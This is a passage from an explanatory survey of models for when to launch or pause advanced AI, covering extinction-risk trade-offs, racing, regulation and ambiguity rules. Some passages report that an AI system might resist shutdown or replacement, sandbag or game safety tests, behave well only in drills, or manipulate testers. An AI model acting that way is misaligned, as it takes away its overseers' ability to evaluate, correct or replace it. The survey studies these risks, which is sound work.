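With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, the ratio on the right is 10. Today's ratio on the left is 6, so society should switch the AI on. The table shows when it should stop.

| Relative risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk | Consumption afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 times today's |
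| 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 1.6 times today's |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 1.3 times today's |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio on the right is 5, and society should never switch the AI on at any of these levels of risk aversion.

The difference is even larger if AI could make everyone infinitely rich. At a risk aversion of 1, utility has no upper limit, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, if a year of life today is worth 6, a year with infinite wealth is worth only 7, so a society should accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction to get it. At 3, the limit is one in thirteen. No one has observed how people value consumption at 55 times today's level, let alone infinite consumption, so we can't determine from evidence which level of risk aversion is right.

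Bostrom notes that in Jones's fuller model, society would accept much more risk if AI also reduced death rates than if it only made people richer. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, because Jones counts them in the same units as the lives at risk.

Houlden adds two features that Jones left out. The first is economic growth without AI. If the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year anyway, society has less to gain from AI, and in one case the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. The second is a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. In most cases the pause reduces welfare slightly because it delays growth. Houlden later found an error in the code for calculating the best pause length. With the corrected code, pausing is better in more cases than the original table showed.

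### Bostrom's case for an early launch

Bostrom also makes longer life the main benefit, but counts only people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so not launching is also dangerous.

The first model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A launch with a risk x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97 per cent. This limit depends on the 1,400-year figure, and would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years.

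The second model lets the developer wait while research makes the launch safer. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, the developer should launch once the risk falls below:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + γ)

Since m₁ is tiny, this rule is almost the same as the minimal model's, except that it uses a person's chance of dying this year instead of civilisation's chance of ending this year. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. With γ at 10 per cent, the launch level is about 19 per cent.

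In further models, the best launch date is later if people care less about later years, because the gain from a very long life shrinks. It is earlier if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. But an appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows that even an infinitely good outcome would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were low enough. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and γ at 10 per cent, waiting is better when the risk is above about 35 per cent, because it raises the chance of success faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

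Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence and before they release it, because they can then study the system itself. Under this assumption, the best plan is often to develop quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The last version adds safety tests. The developer initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, equally likely, with a mean of 50 per cent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. One pass lowers the mean to about 20 per cent, mostly by making the highest levels unlikely. It barely helps distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk, because those systems pass 90 and 80 per cent of the time. The developer should therefore choose a rule for responding to test results instead of a date. The tests are informative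 only if a dangerous system fails them as often as assumed here, and a system that recognises tests might fail less often.

### Numbers, and whose losses count

Much of the disagreement about waiting is over how much is lost with each year of delay. In the table, γ stays at 10 per cent and the launch risk starts at 20 per cent.

| What the decision-maker wants to protect | Yearly risk while waiting | Launch once the risk is below | Wait |
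|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation as a whole | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| One threatened state | 1% | 9% | 8 years |
| The lives of people now alive | 2.5% | 19% | 4 months |

In Bostrom's model, more than half of the people alive today would die during the 30-year wait, but the chance that civilisation survives would rise from 80 to 96 per cent. Two people who accept these numbers could still disagree about whether to wait if only one of them gives weight to future generations, and no safety test can settle that disagreement.

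Counting future generations can justify much longer delays. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* showed that even a very long delay can then be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. His 2026 paper leaves that view for later work and states that its models do not by themselves support any policy.

Other disagreements are about facts, including Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. That rate gives the right average lifespan but more than triples the number of deaths in the first year, because most people die old. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the world's eight billion. With 0.8 per cent in the formula, the launch level falls from 19 to about 7 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the wait is then several years instead of a few months, even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

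Critics of the paper have also questioned whether its way of counting lives makes sense. In the first model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject the certain killing, yet anyone who gives even slight weight to future generations should prefer it to the gamble, since the survivors could have descendants. One possible answer is that choosing to kill people is worse than exposing everyone to the same risk, but this relies on a moral rule that the models leave out and that might also forbid the launch.

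A related reply is that many people now alive want not only long lives for themselves but also for their children to do well and for humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that family ties roughly cancel, because the old care about the young and the young care about the old. But no opposing wish similarly offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

Critics have also suggested that the rule would delay the launch forever, since the people alive in each later year would again choose to wait. This doesn't happen in the basic model, because the acceptable level of risk stays the same from year to year while the actual risk falls towards it. But Bostrom acknowledges that real decision-makers might keep postponing, either because they give more weight to immediate dangers than to distant ones or because the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

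### Häggström's objection

Häggström rejects the comparison of benefits and risks that developers now make on everyone's behalf. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger and two members of their family. Any sensible passenger would refuse. A developer releasing a powerful AI model offers a much bigger benefit, but it puts eight billion people at risk, does not know the probability of disaster and has not asked anyone's permission.

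The taxi and the operating theatre suggest different answers mainly because refusing has different consequences in each. The passenger loses five minutes, while Bostrom's patient will soon die without surgery. But both can refuse. Häggström considers whether developers need informed consent from everyone affected, as doctors need it from a patient, and concludes that this would not work because giving each person a veto would stop almost every large project. He asks instead for democratic approval, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

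He thinks a one in a million chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, deserves serious weight. He doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He also doesn't rely on future generations, although counting 10^16 future people would raise the figure to ten billion. He thinks the threat to people now alive is reason enough to act.

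Häggström believes the current risk is at least 10 per cent, well above any level he would accept, but he gives no calculation for this estimate. He argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he doubts that their present tests can show this. The tests cover only a fraction of the situations a model will meet, a capable model might deliberately do badly on them, and a dangerous model could manipulate the staff who run them.

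His argument is strongest against a developer who has not shown that its estimate of the risk is sound. It is weaker as an argument for waiting indefinitely, because he says little about the people who would die in the meantime. Bostrom's models count those deaths, but they leave open whether a few companies should decide.

### The case against delay

Even someone who would prefer a later launch might oppose a particular pause. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or from civilian laboratories into secret military ones. Computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, making later progress sudden and harder to control. A pause that comes too early could also make people unwilling to accept another one later, when safety researchers would have more to study.

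The risk that a pause becomes a permanent ban depends on who imposes it. A leading developer acting alone can pause only until a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban could last much longer and would need strong enforcement, which Bostrom fears could become oppressive.

The paper does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. In the minimal model, a pause that drives work to a less careful developer raises p, and a pause that prolongs other dangers increases their total. If a year's pause lowers the launch risk from 20 to 18 per cent but has a one in ten chance of shifting the launch to a developer with a 50 per cent risk, the pause raises the average risk to 21.2 per cent.

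### Limits on the speed of deployment

A developer can expand in stages instead of launching fully or waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm that learns about a new technology in two ways. It learns by doing, as it uses the technology on a larger scale, and by waiting, as slow side effects appear. Learning by doing is risky because the firm cannot scale back in the model, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

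In the model, the technology is either good or bad for society. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it may also care too little about harm or gain too much from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit gives the regulator the highest expected benefit it can guarantee without knowing exactly what the firm knows or wants. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further. For example, it might allow an AI system in 10 hospitals in the first year and in 50 in the second if no serious failure has occurred.

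The speed limit works because the firm can still go slower. If it stays below the limit, it probably expects to learn something that could make expansion a mistake, and society gains from that caution. A tax on expansion could discourage the firm even when its information was good. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only rule of this kind that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

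The result also holds if waiting gives society time to make a bad technology safe. But the model has only one firm and assumes the regulator can enforce its cap. The hospital example assumes failures at ten hospitals are survivable. If the first failure anywhere could be terminal, limiting the scale helps only to the extent that it makes that failure less likely.

### Promising both safety and speed

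Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that development will not fall so far behind that a rival overtakes it. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Gan separates the danger of having a capable model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of each step to a stronger model, which doesn't depend on how quickly the step is taken. A pause prevents the second danger for as long as the pause lasts, but it doesn't prevent the first. Safety research reduces both, and what researchers learn from one model also protects against later ones. Nobody knows how much protection a month of research provides.

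The paper's numbers follow a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The deadline adds 12 months, giving the developer 30 in total. The ceiling on risk is a rate of about 4.9 per cent a month for three companies combined. Without safety research, the final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it nearly six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take 17.2 months. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no plan can meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

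Besides meeting that condition, the developer needs computing power to improve its models. Gan therefore proposes that it spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow its original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so development work that would have taken half of the developer's computing power takes only one eighth, and the rest can go to safety. Under this plan, the developer keeps both promises if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, the total risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years.

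A monthly ceiling does not by itself keep the total risk low. If the monthly risk stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77 per cent. Gan's plan has a much lower total risk because its monthly risk reaches the ceiling only at the end. A regulator that wants to limit the total risk should set a ceiling on that too.

The scenario's inputs are a forecasting group's judgements, and Gan does not present them as estimates. The model also assumes that the company obeys the rule and that the danger ends once the final model is complete. It represents the rival only as a deadline, although the rival's behaviour may determine whether waiting is possible.

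### When a rival will not wait

The value of waiting depends on still having the choice later, and a rival can take that choice away. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). The winner takes nearly the whole prize, but a catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it.

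Suppose the prize is worth 100, each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and either player's system has a 20 per cent chance of causing one. A player who deploys first expects 80 from the prize minus 200 from the risk, or −120. If the rival deploys first, the player gets no prize and still bears the risk, for −200. Deploying first is better by 80. If each player would lose 2,000 instead, the figures are −320 and −400, and the difference is still 80. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the difference because the player's expected loss from it is the same whoever deploys first. Both players would be better off if neither deployed, because each would then get zero.

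Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so, and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. The region disappears if whoever deploys is liable for both players' losses, or if the winner has to share enough of the prize. In the example, an equal split would remove any advantage of going first. Liability is a less convincing remedy for a terminal failure, since nobody may be left to collect damages. Tan replies that it can still deter a player beforehand. That seems more likely if the player has to buy insurance or put down a deposit in advance.

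The cancellation requires the rival to deploy regardless of what the player does. If the rival might also hold back, a player who waits loses, on average, 200 multiplied by the chance that the rival deploys. Holding back is better if that chance is below 60 per cent. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 2,000, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, so here a worse catastrophe encourages restraint. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Agreements that let each side check what the other is doing are therefore most useful before either side believes the race has started.

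The cancellation also weakens if one player is more careful than the other. If the rival's system had only a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected loss from letting the rival go first would be 50 instead of 200, and the more dangerous player should hold back.

### Systems that prevent their own replacement

The earlier sections assumed that an owner who decides to replace a system can do so, but a sufficiently capable AI system might stop them. Häggström summarises the usual argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its owner, because it can't pursue the goal after someone shuts it down. If the system resisted replacement successfully, a repairable failure would become a terminal one, because the owner could see the failures and afford a replacement but would no longer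 control the system.

In the running example, starting with A is better than buying B only if the owner would replace A in at least half of the cases where its failure rate proves high. Managers must be able to replace A as well as willing, which was the earlier concern, so the two probabilities multiply. If managers would try to replace A in 80 per cent of the bad cases and replacement would be possible in 60 per cent of those, A would be replaced in only 48 per cent of the bad cases, and the buyer should choose B.

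The owner should estimate the chance that a replacement would succeed when the system has failed. A system with a fault in its goals may fail more often and also resist replacement more, so easily replacing a well-behaved system is little evidence that a faulty one could be replaced. Practice replacements are worth running, but a system that recognises a drill might cooperate in it and resist later. It is safer if, from the beginning, the system cannot control the power supply, the backups or the decision to switch to another system.

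*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers how long a design could last if nobody could replace it. It argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions drift as their members die and successors reinterpret the rules, but digital systems can store exact copies of their goals, compare the copies to correct errors, and restore earlier versions of themselves. Such an institution would also need enough power to defend itself, which it might have if, for example, most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up.

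The claim is about what would be possible, not how likely anyone is to do it. It also requires an extremely low failure rate. At 0.1 per cent a year, an institution would have almost no chance of lasting even 10,000 years. For a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million years, its failure rate would have to be below about 0.00007 per cent a year. Error correction could protect the stored goals that well, but it is harder to be confident that the institution would withstand every outside threat for that long.

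If the goals were wrong, a low failure rate would make the outcome worse, because the mistake would last longer. The people who set up such an institution would have to include, from the start, a way to revise its goals that the institution could not later remove.

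## Choosing when no probability can be defended

The running example gives design A's two possible failure rates equal weight, but a buyer may have no grounds for doing so. Experts might agree that A fails at either 1 or 9 per cent a year, depending on whether a rare kind of input turns up in service, but have no evidence about how likely that input is. Economists call this ambiguity, meaning uncertainty for which nobody can defend a single probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference helps only a buyer who can defend at least one belief about the rate, such as an even chance that it is 1 per cent or less.

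### The probability at which the choice changes

The buyer may not need a precise probability. If it can replace A after two years, starting with A costs $7.5 million at the low rate and $37.0 million at the high rate, whereas B costs $30 million either way. If q is the chance of the high rate, the expected cost of starting with A is 7.5 + 29.5q million dollars, which reaches $30 million when q is about 76 per cent. If one expert put the chance at 20 per cent and another at 60, the buyer should still start with A under either estimate.

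Experts who refuse to give a number may be willing to make a comparison. The buyer can ask whether they would rather win a prize if A's rate turns out to be high, or if they draw a red ball from a bag of 76 red and 24 white balls. If they prefer the bag, they think the chance of the high rate is below 76 per cent.

| What the buyer can do if A's rate is high | Cost at the high rate | B is better if the chance of the high rate is above |
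|---|---|---|
| Replace A in year 2 for $30m | $37.0m | 76% |
| Replace A in year 2 for $38m | $44.5m | 61% |
| Replace A in year 2 for $45m | $51.1m | 52% |
| Nothing | $67.7m | 37% |

The question is easiest to answer when the threshold is near 0 or 100 per cent. If replacement costs $45 million, the threshold is close to 50 per cent, and experts with no evidence about the rare input probably cannot say whether their probability is above or below it.

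### Worst cases and regrets

If nobody can tell whether the probability is above or below the threshold, the buyer needs a rule that doesn't depend on the probability. The table gives the cost of three policies in millions of dollars. Regret is how much more a policy costs than the cheapest policy at the same failure rate.

| Policy | Cost at 1% | Cost at 9% | Regret at 1% | Regret at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
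| Keep A for good | 7.5 | 67.7 | 0 | 37.7 |
| Buy B now | 30.0 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Start with A, replace it after two years if the rate is high | 7.5 | 37.0 | 0 | 7.0 |

The buyer can rule out keeping A permanently, because starting with A and reviewing it costs the same at the low rate and $30.7 million less at the high rate. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability that the decision-maker considers possible. By that standard, it is objectively rational to choose reviewing A over keeping it permanently. The standard does not settle the choice between reviewing A and buying B, since each is cheaper at one of the two rates.

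Under the worst-case rule, the buyer chooses B because its highest possible cost, $30 million, is the lowest of any policy. Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested, the buyer chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. That policy is to start with A and review it, which limits regret to $7.0 million instead of $22.5 million.

The rules disagree because the worst-case rule uses only the costs at the high rate, where B saves $7.0 million. It leaves out the extra $22.5 million that B costs if the rate is low. The regret rule compares the two amounts.

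With two rates and two policies, the regret rule always gives the same answer as assigning the rates equal probabilities, so a buyer who uses it to avoid weighting the rates has in effect weighted them equally. Here, reviewing A has the smaller regret because 37.0 − 30 is less than 30 − 7.5. This is equivalent to 7.5 + 37.0 being less than 30 + 30, which is the comparison the buyer would make if it thought the two rates equally likely.

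A buyer with many sites could reduce its largest regret further by using both designs. If it installed A at 76 per cent of its sites and B at the rest, and all costs were proportional to the number of sites, its regret would be about $5.3 million at either rate. But testing and approving a second design would probably cost more than the $1.7 million reduction in regret.

### When the buyer can defend a range

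Many buyers know something about the probability but not enough to choose a single figure. Gilboa and Schmeidler give a rule for this case in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal version 1989). The decision-maker considers a set of priors, calculates each option's expected utility under the prior that is worst for it, and chooses the option with the highest result.

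Their starting point is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls. A second also contains 100 black and red balls, but nobody knows how many of each. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. Many don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability fits these preferences. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on black must think that black has a less than even chance in the second. The same reasoning applies to red, but the two chances must add up to one.

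A set of priors does fit. If someone thinks the second urn could contain anything from 40 to 60 black balls, the lowest expected value of a bet on either colour is $40, while a bet on the first urn is worth $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they followed this rule. Most of the axioms are standard, such as ranking all the options consistently. Two are more specific:

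- *Certainty independence.* Someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it after both are combined, in the same proportion, with the same fixed outcome.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* Someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much. In the second urn, for example, tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

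If the AI buyer believes that the chance of the high rate is between 30 and 60 per cent, starting with A and reviewing it has an expected cost of at most $25.2 million, so the buyer should choose this option over B. The buyer should choose B only if the range extends above 76 per cent. If the range covers every probability from 0 to 100 per cent, the rule becomes the worst-case rule.

The theorem shows that a person with these preferences acts as if they had a particular set of priors in mind. It does not determine which priors to include, so the organisation buying the system still has to decide whether 60 or 80 per cent is the highest chance it should take seriously.

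### Ambiguity and the decision to wait

Economists have also applied this rule to investments that a firm can postpone. In *Irreversible investment and Knightian uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2007) found that greater ambiguity lowers the value of an opportunity to make an irreversible investment, whereas greater risk (uncertainty with known probabilities) raises it.

Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) explain this in a working paper of the same title, using the example of a firm that owns a patent and must build a factory to use it. The firm can build now, or wait until next year and build only if there is a boom. Suppose the factory costs $100 million and earns $30 million this year. Next year it will earn $150 million in a boom or $50 million in a slump. These figures are hypothetical and ignore interest.

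If the chance of a boom is 50 per cent, building now has an expected value of 30 − 100 + 100, or $30 million. Waiting is worth half of $50 million, or $25 million, so the firm should build.

| Case | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom has a 50% chance | $30m | $25m | Build |
| More risk: next year's earnings are $170m or $30m | $30m | $35m | Wait |
| More ambiguity: boom has a 30 to 70% chance | $10m | $15m | Wait |

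More risk and more ambiguity both lead the firm to wait, but more risk raises the patent's value to $35 million, while more ambiguity lowers it to $15 million. Risk raises the value because a firm that waits can benefit from a bigger boom and avoid a deeper slump. An ambiguity-averse firm calculates the values of building now and of waiting using the lowest chance of a boom, 30 per cent. This reduces the value of building now more than the value of waiting, because a firm that has already built suffers the slump.

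Nishimura and Ozaki extend the result to an investment whose profits vary continuously, as in the rule for investing under continuing uncertainty described earlier. The firm acts as if yearly profit growth will be κσ below its best estimate, where σ is the volatility and κ measures the ambiguity. With the earlier inputs (volatility of 20 per cent, a discount rate of 4 per cent and no expected growth), a firm without ambiguity should invest $30 million once yearly profits reach $2.4 million. If κ is 0.1, it should wait until they reach about $2.8 million.

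For an AI buyer who uses A while waiting to buy B, the worst case is that A has a high failure rate, which makes buying B now look better. The worst case for the firm with the patent is a slump, which makes building now look worse, so this result does not make ambiguity about A a reason to delay buying B. The result applies more closely to a buyer who knows the old system's costs well but is unsure how much a new one would save.

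### Objections to both rules

Critics of the worst-case rule say it is too cautious. In the running example, it selects B whenever the list of possible failure rates includes one above the break-even rate of 4 per cent, however unlikely that rate is. The buyer would give up a possible saving of $22.5 million to avoid a possible loss of $7.0 million. Using a range of probabilities makes the rule less cautious, but only if the buyer can justify leaving some probabilities out.

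The result also depends on which failure rates someone lists. *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* points out that models such as Nishimura and Ozaki's replace the firm's best estimate with the worst value, so the figure depends only on the range of possible outcomes. The regret rule has the same weakness. If an expert adds a failure rate above about 25 per cent a year, A's failures before the two-year review would cost so much at that rate that the regret rule also favours B.

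Another problem with the regret rule is that the choice between two designs can depend on a third that the buyer does not want. Suppose a vendor offers design E, built for the rare inputs that make A fail. Its total cost is $45 million if those inputs never appear and $10 million if they do, because it then saves a lot of staff time. At the high rate, the best available cost becomes $10 million, so the regret from starting with A rises from $7.0 million to $27.0 million. The largest regret from B is still $22.5 million, and E's is $37.5 million. Adding E therefore switches the buyer's choice from A to B. It does not change the choice under the worst-case rule.

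A buyer that uses either rule should settle the list of failure rates and designs before anyone calculates the results. Otherwise a manager who prefers B can get it chosen by adding an extreme rate or an unsuitable design. The buyer should also record why it left out any rate that an expert proposed.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a broader version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

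The same can happen to the owner of a single installation of A, which becomes more expensive to replace each year. Even at the high failure rate, A has a 41 per cent chance of lasting ten years without failing, so the owner may still believe it is reliable.

Collingridge, who did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma, advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose errors they can find quickly and correct cheaply. For a buyer with 100 copies of A, this advice agrees with the calculation above, because two years of service will probably reveal the failure rate while replacement is still affordable.

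The two rules also give the same answer when errors are slow to appear. For a buyer with one installation, the earlier plan of replacing A after its first failure has an expected cost of $11.0 million at the low rate and $54.6 million at the high rate. The plan's largest regret is $24.6 million, compared with $22.5 million for B, so the buyer should choose B under either rule.

Collingridge's advice is less helpful when both choices are hard to correct. If A would rarely have failed, buying B wastes $22.5 million that the buyer cannot recover. The buyer may never discover the mistake, because it has no record of A in service. By Collingridge's standard this is a poor decision, yet the loss is limited and the buyer may be able to afford it. The buyer also cannot use the advice to decide how much to pay for a design that is easier to replace, because that amount depends on the probability of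 a replacement, which the buyer could not defend.

### A quota when the regulator doesn't know what a firm will learn

A regulator may have to make rules for a technology that a firm will come to understand better than the regulator does. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm learns. In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, expansion is irreversible, and the firm always wants to expand at least as far as the regulator would.

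The best rule is to charge the firm a fixed fee to take part, then let it expand up to a quota at no further charge. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a regulatory sandbox, in which firms can test new products within set limits.

For example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI system for hospitals is harmful. For each hospital that uses it, the firm gains $1 million if the system is beneficial and loses $2 million if it is harmful. The public gains and loses the same amounts, but a harmful system also costs the public $0.1 million times the square of the number of hospitals using it, perhaps because failures spread between them.

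The firm expects to gain $0.4 million per hospital, so without regulation it would keep expanding. At 100 hospitals, it would expect to gain $40 million while the public would expect to lose $160 million. The best quota maximises the combined expected gain of the firm and the public, which is 0.8n − 0.02n² million dollars for n hospitals. That quota is 20 hospitals. The fee is $8 million, the firm's entire expected gain from 20 hospitals.

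The rule guarantees the public an expected benefit of $8 million, including the fee. If the firm learns nothing, it expands to 20 hospitals and the public gets the $8 million. If it learns early that the system is probably harmful, it stops sooner, and the public is better off because it would have wanted to stop too. If the firm becomes more optimistic, it still has to stop at 20. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm might learn nothing, and then $8 million is the most any rule can achieve.

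A tax on each additional hospital would offer less protection. If the harm would come as a sudden disaster, each month without one makes the firm more confident, and it may keep expanding despite the tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the public's expected loss can then grow without limit.

They accept that the quota is sometimes too strict. A firm may have strong evidence that its system is safe, so that everyone would gain if the firm expanded further, but the regulator cannot distinguish this from weaker evidence that satisfies only the firm. The regulator can raise or lower the quota when its own beliefs change, so its experts and tests still matter.

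The model covers ambiguity about what the firm will learn, but not about whether the technology is harmful. The regulator still needs a starting probability of harm, such as the 20 per cent in the example, to calculate the fee and the quota. If the experts cannot agree on that figure, the regulator can check how much the quota changes across the range they propose. Lowering the probability from 20 to 10 per cent would raise the quota from 20 hospitals to 70.

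### Committing before anyone knows how safety research works

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the regret rule to AI developers, using the same 18-month scenario as Gan's paper on risk ceilings. At full speed, a developer uses 50 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5 per cent to do safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

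A regulator must choose one fixed split of computing power before it knows how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is less productive than expected or protects less well against stronger models. In others, danger continues after the 18 months, or safety research also makes AI more capable. Regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the best split the regulator could have chosen had it known which possibility was true.

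In the main case, customers may lose services worth up to 11.5 per cent of what they would have received over the 18 months. They can also use all the computing power that becomes available once development ends. The regulator then chooses 50 per cent for capability, 14.5 per cent for safety and 35.5 per cent for customers. In the ten possibilities where safety research does not make AI more capable, no other split Gan considers does better, so the regulator loses nothing by committing early.

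In the other three, regret is as high as 5.9 percentage points. If safety research also speeds up development, customers get better models sooner and lose less than expected. A regulator who knew this could have moved more computing power to safety without exceeding the limit on customers' losses. Finding out whether safety research has this effect would therefore remove the 5.9 points of regret. The largest regret would remain if the regulator learned only whether safety research is unproductive. If the two questions cost about the same to investigate, the regulator should first find out whether safety research speeds up development.

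A choice with little regret can still carry a large risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the chosen split leaves a 97 per cent chance of catastrophe, yet it has no regret because every other split on the list is at least as bad. A regulator who saw only the regret might think the rule was safe.

Another reason the regret is small is that Gan compares the rule only with other fixed splits. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the chosen split leaves a 58 per cent chance of catastrophe. Elsewhere in the paper, Gan finds a plan that puts more than a third of computing power into safety at the start, reduces the share later, and leaves a 51 per cent chance within the same limit on customers' losses. Compared with that plan, the fixed split has a regret of about 7 percentage points instead of zero.
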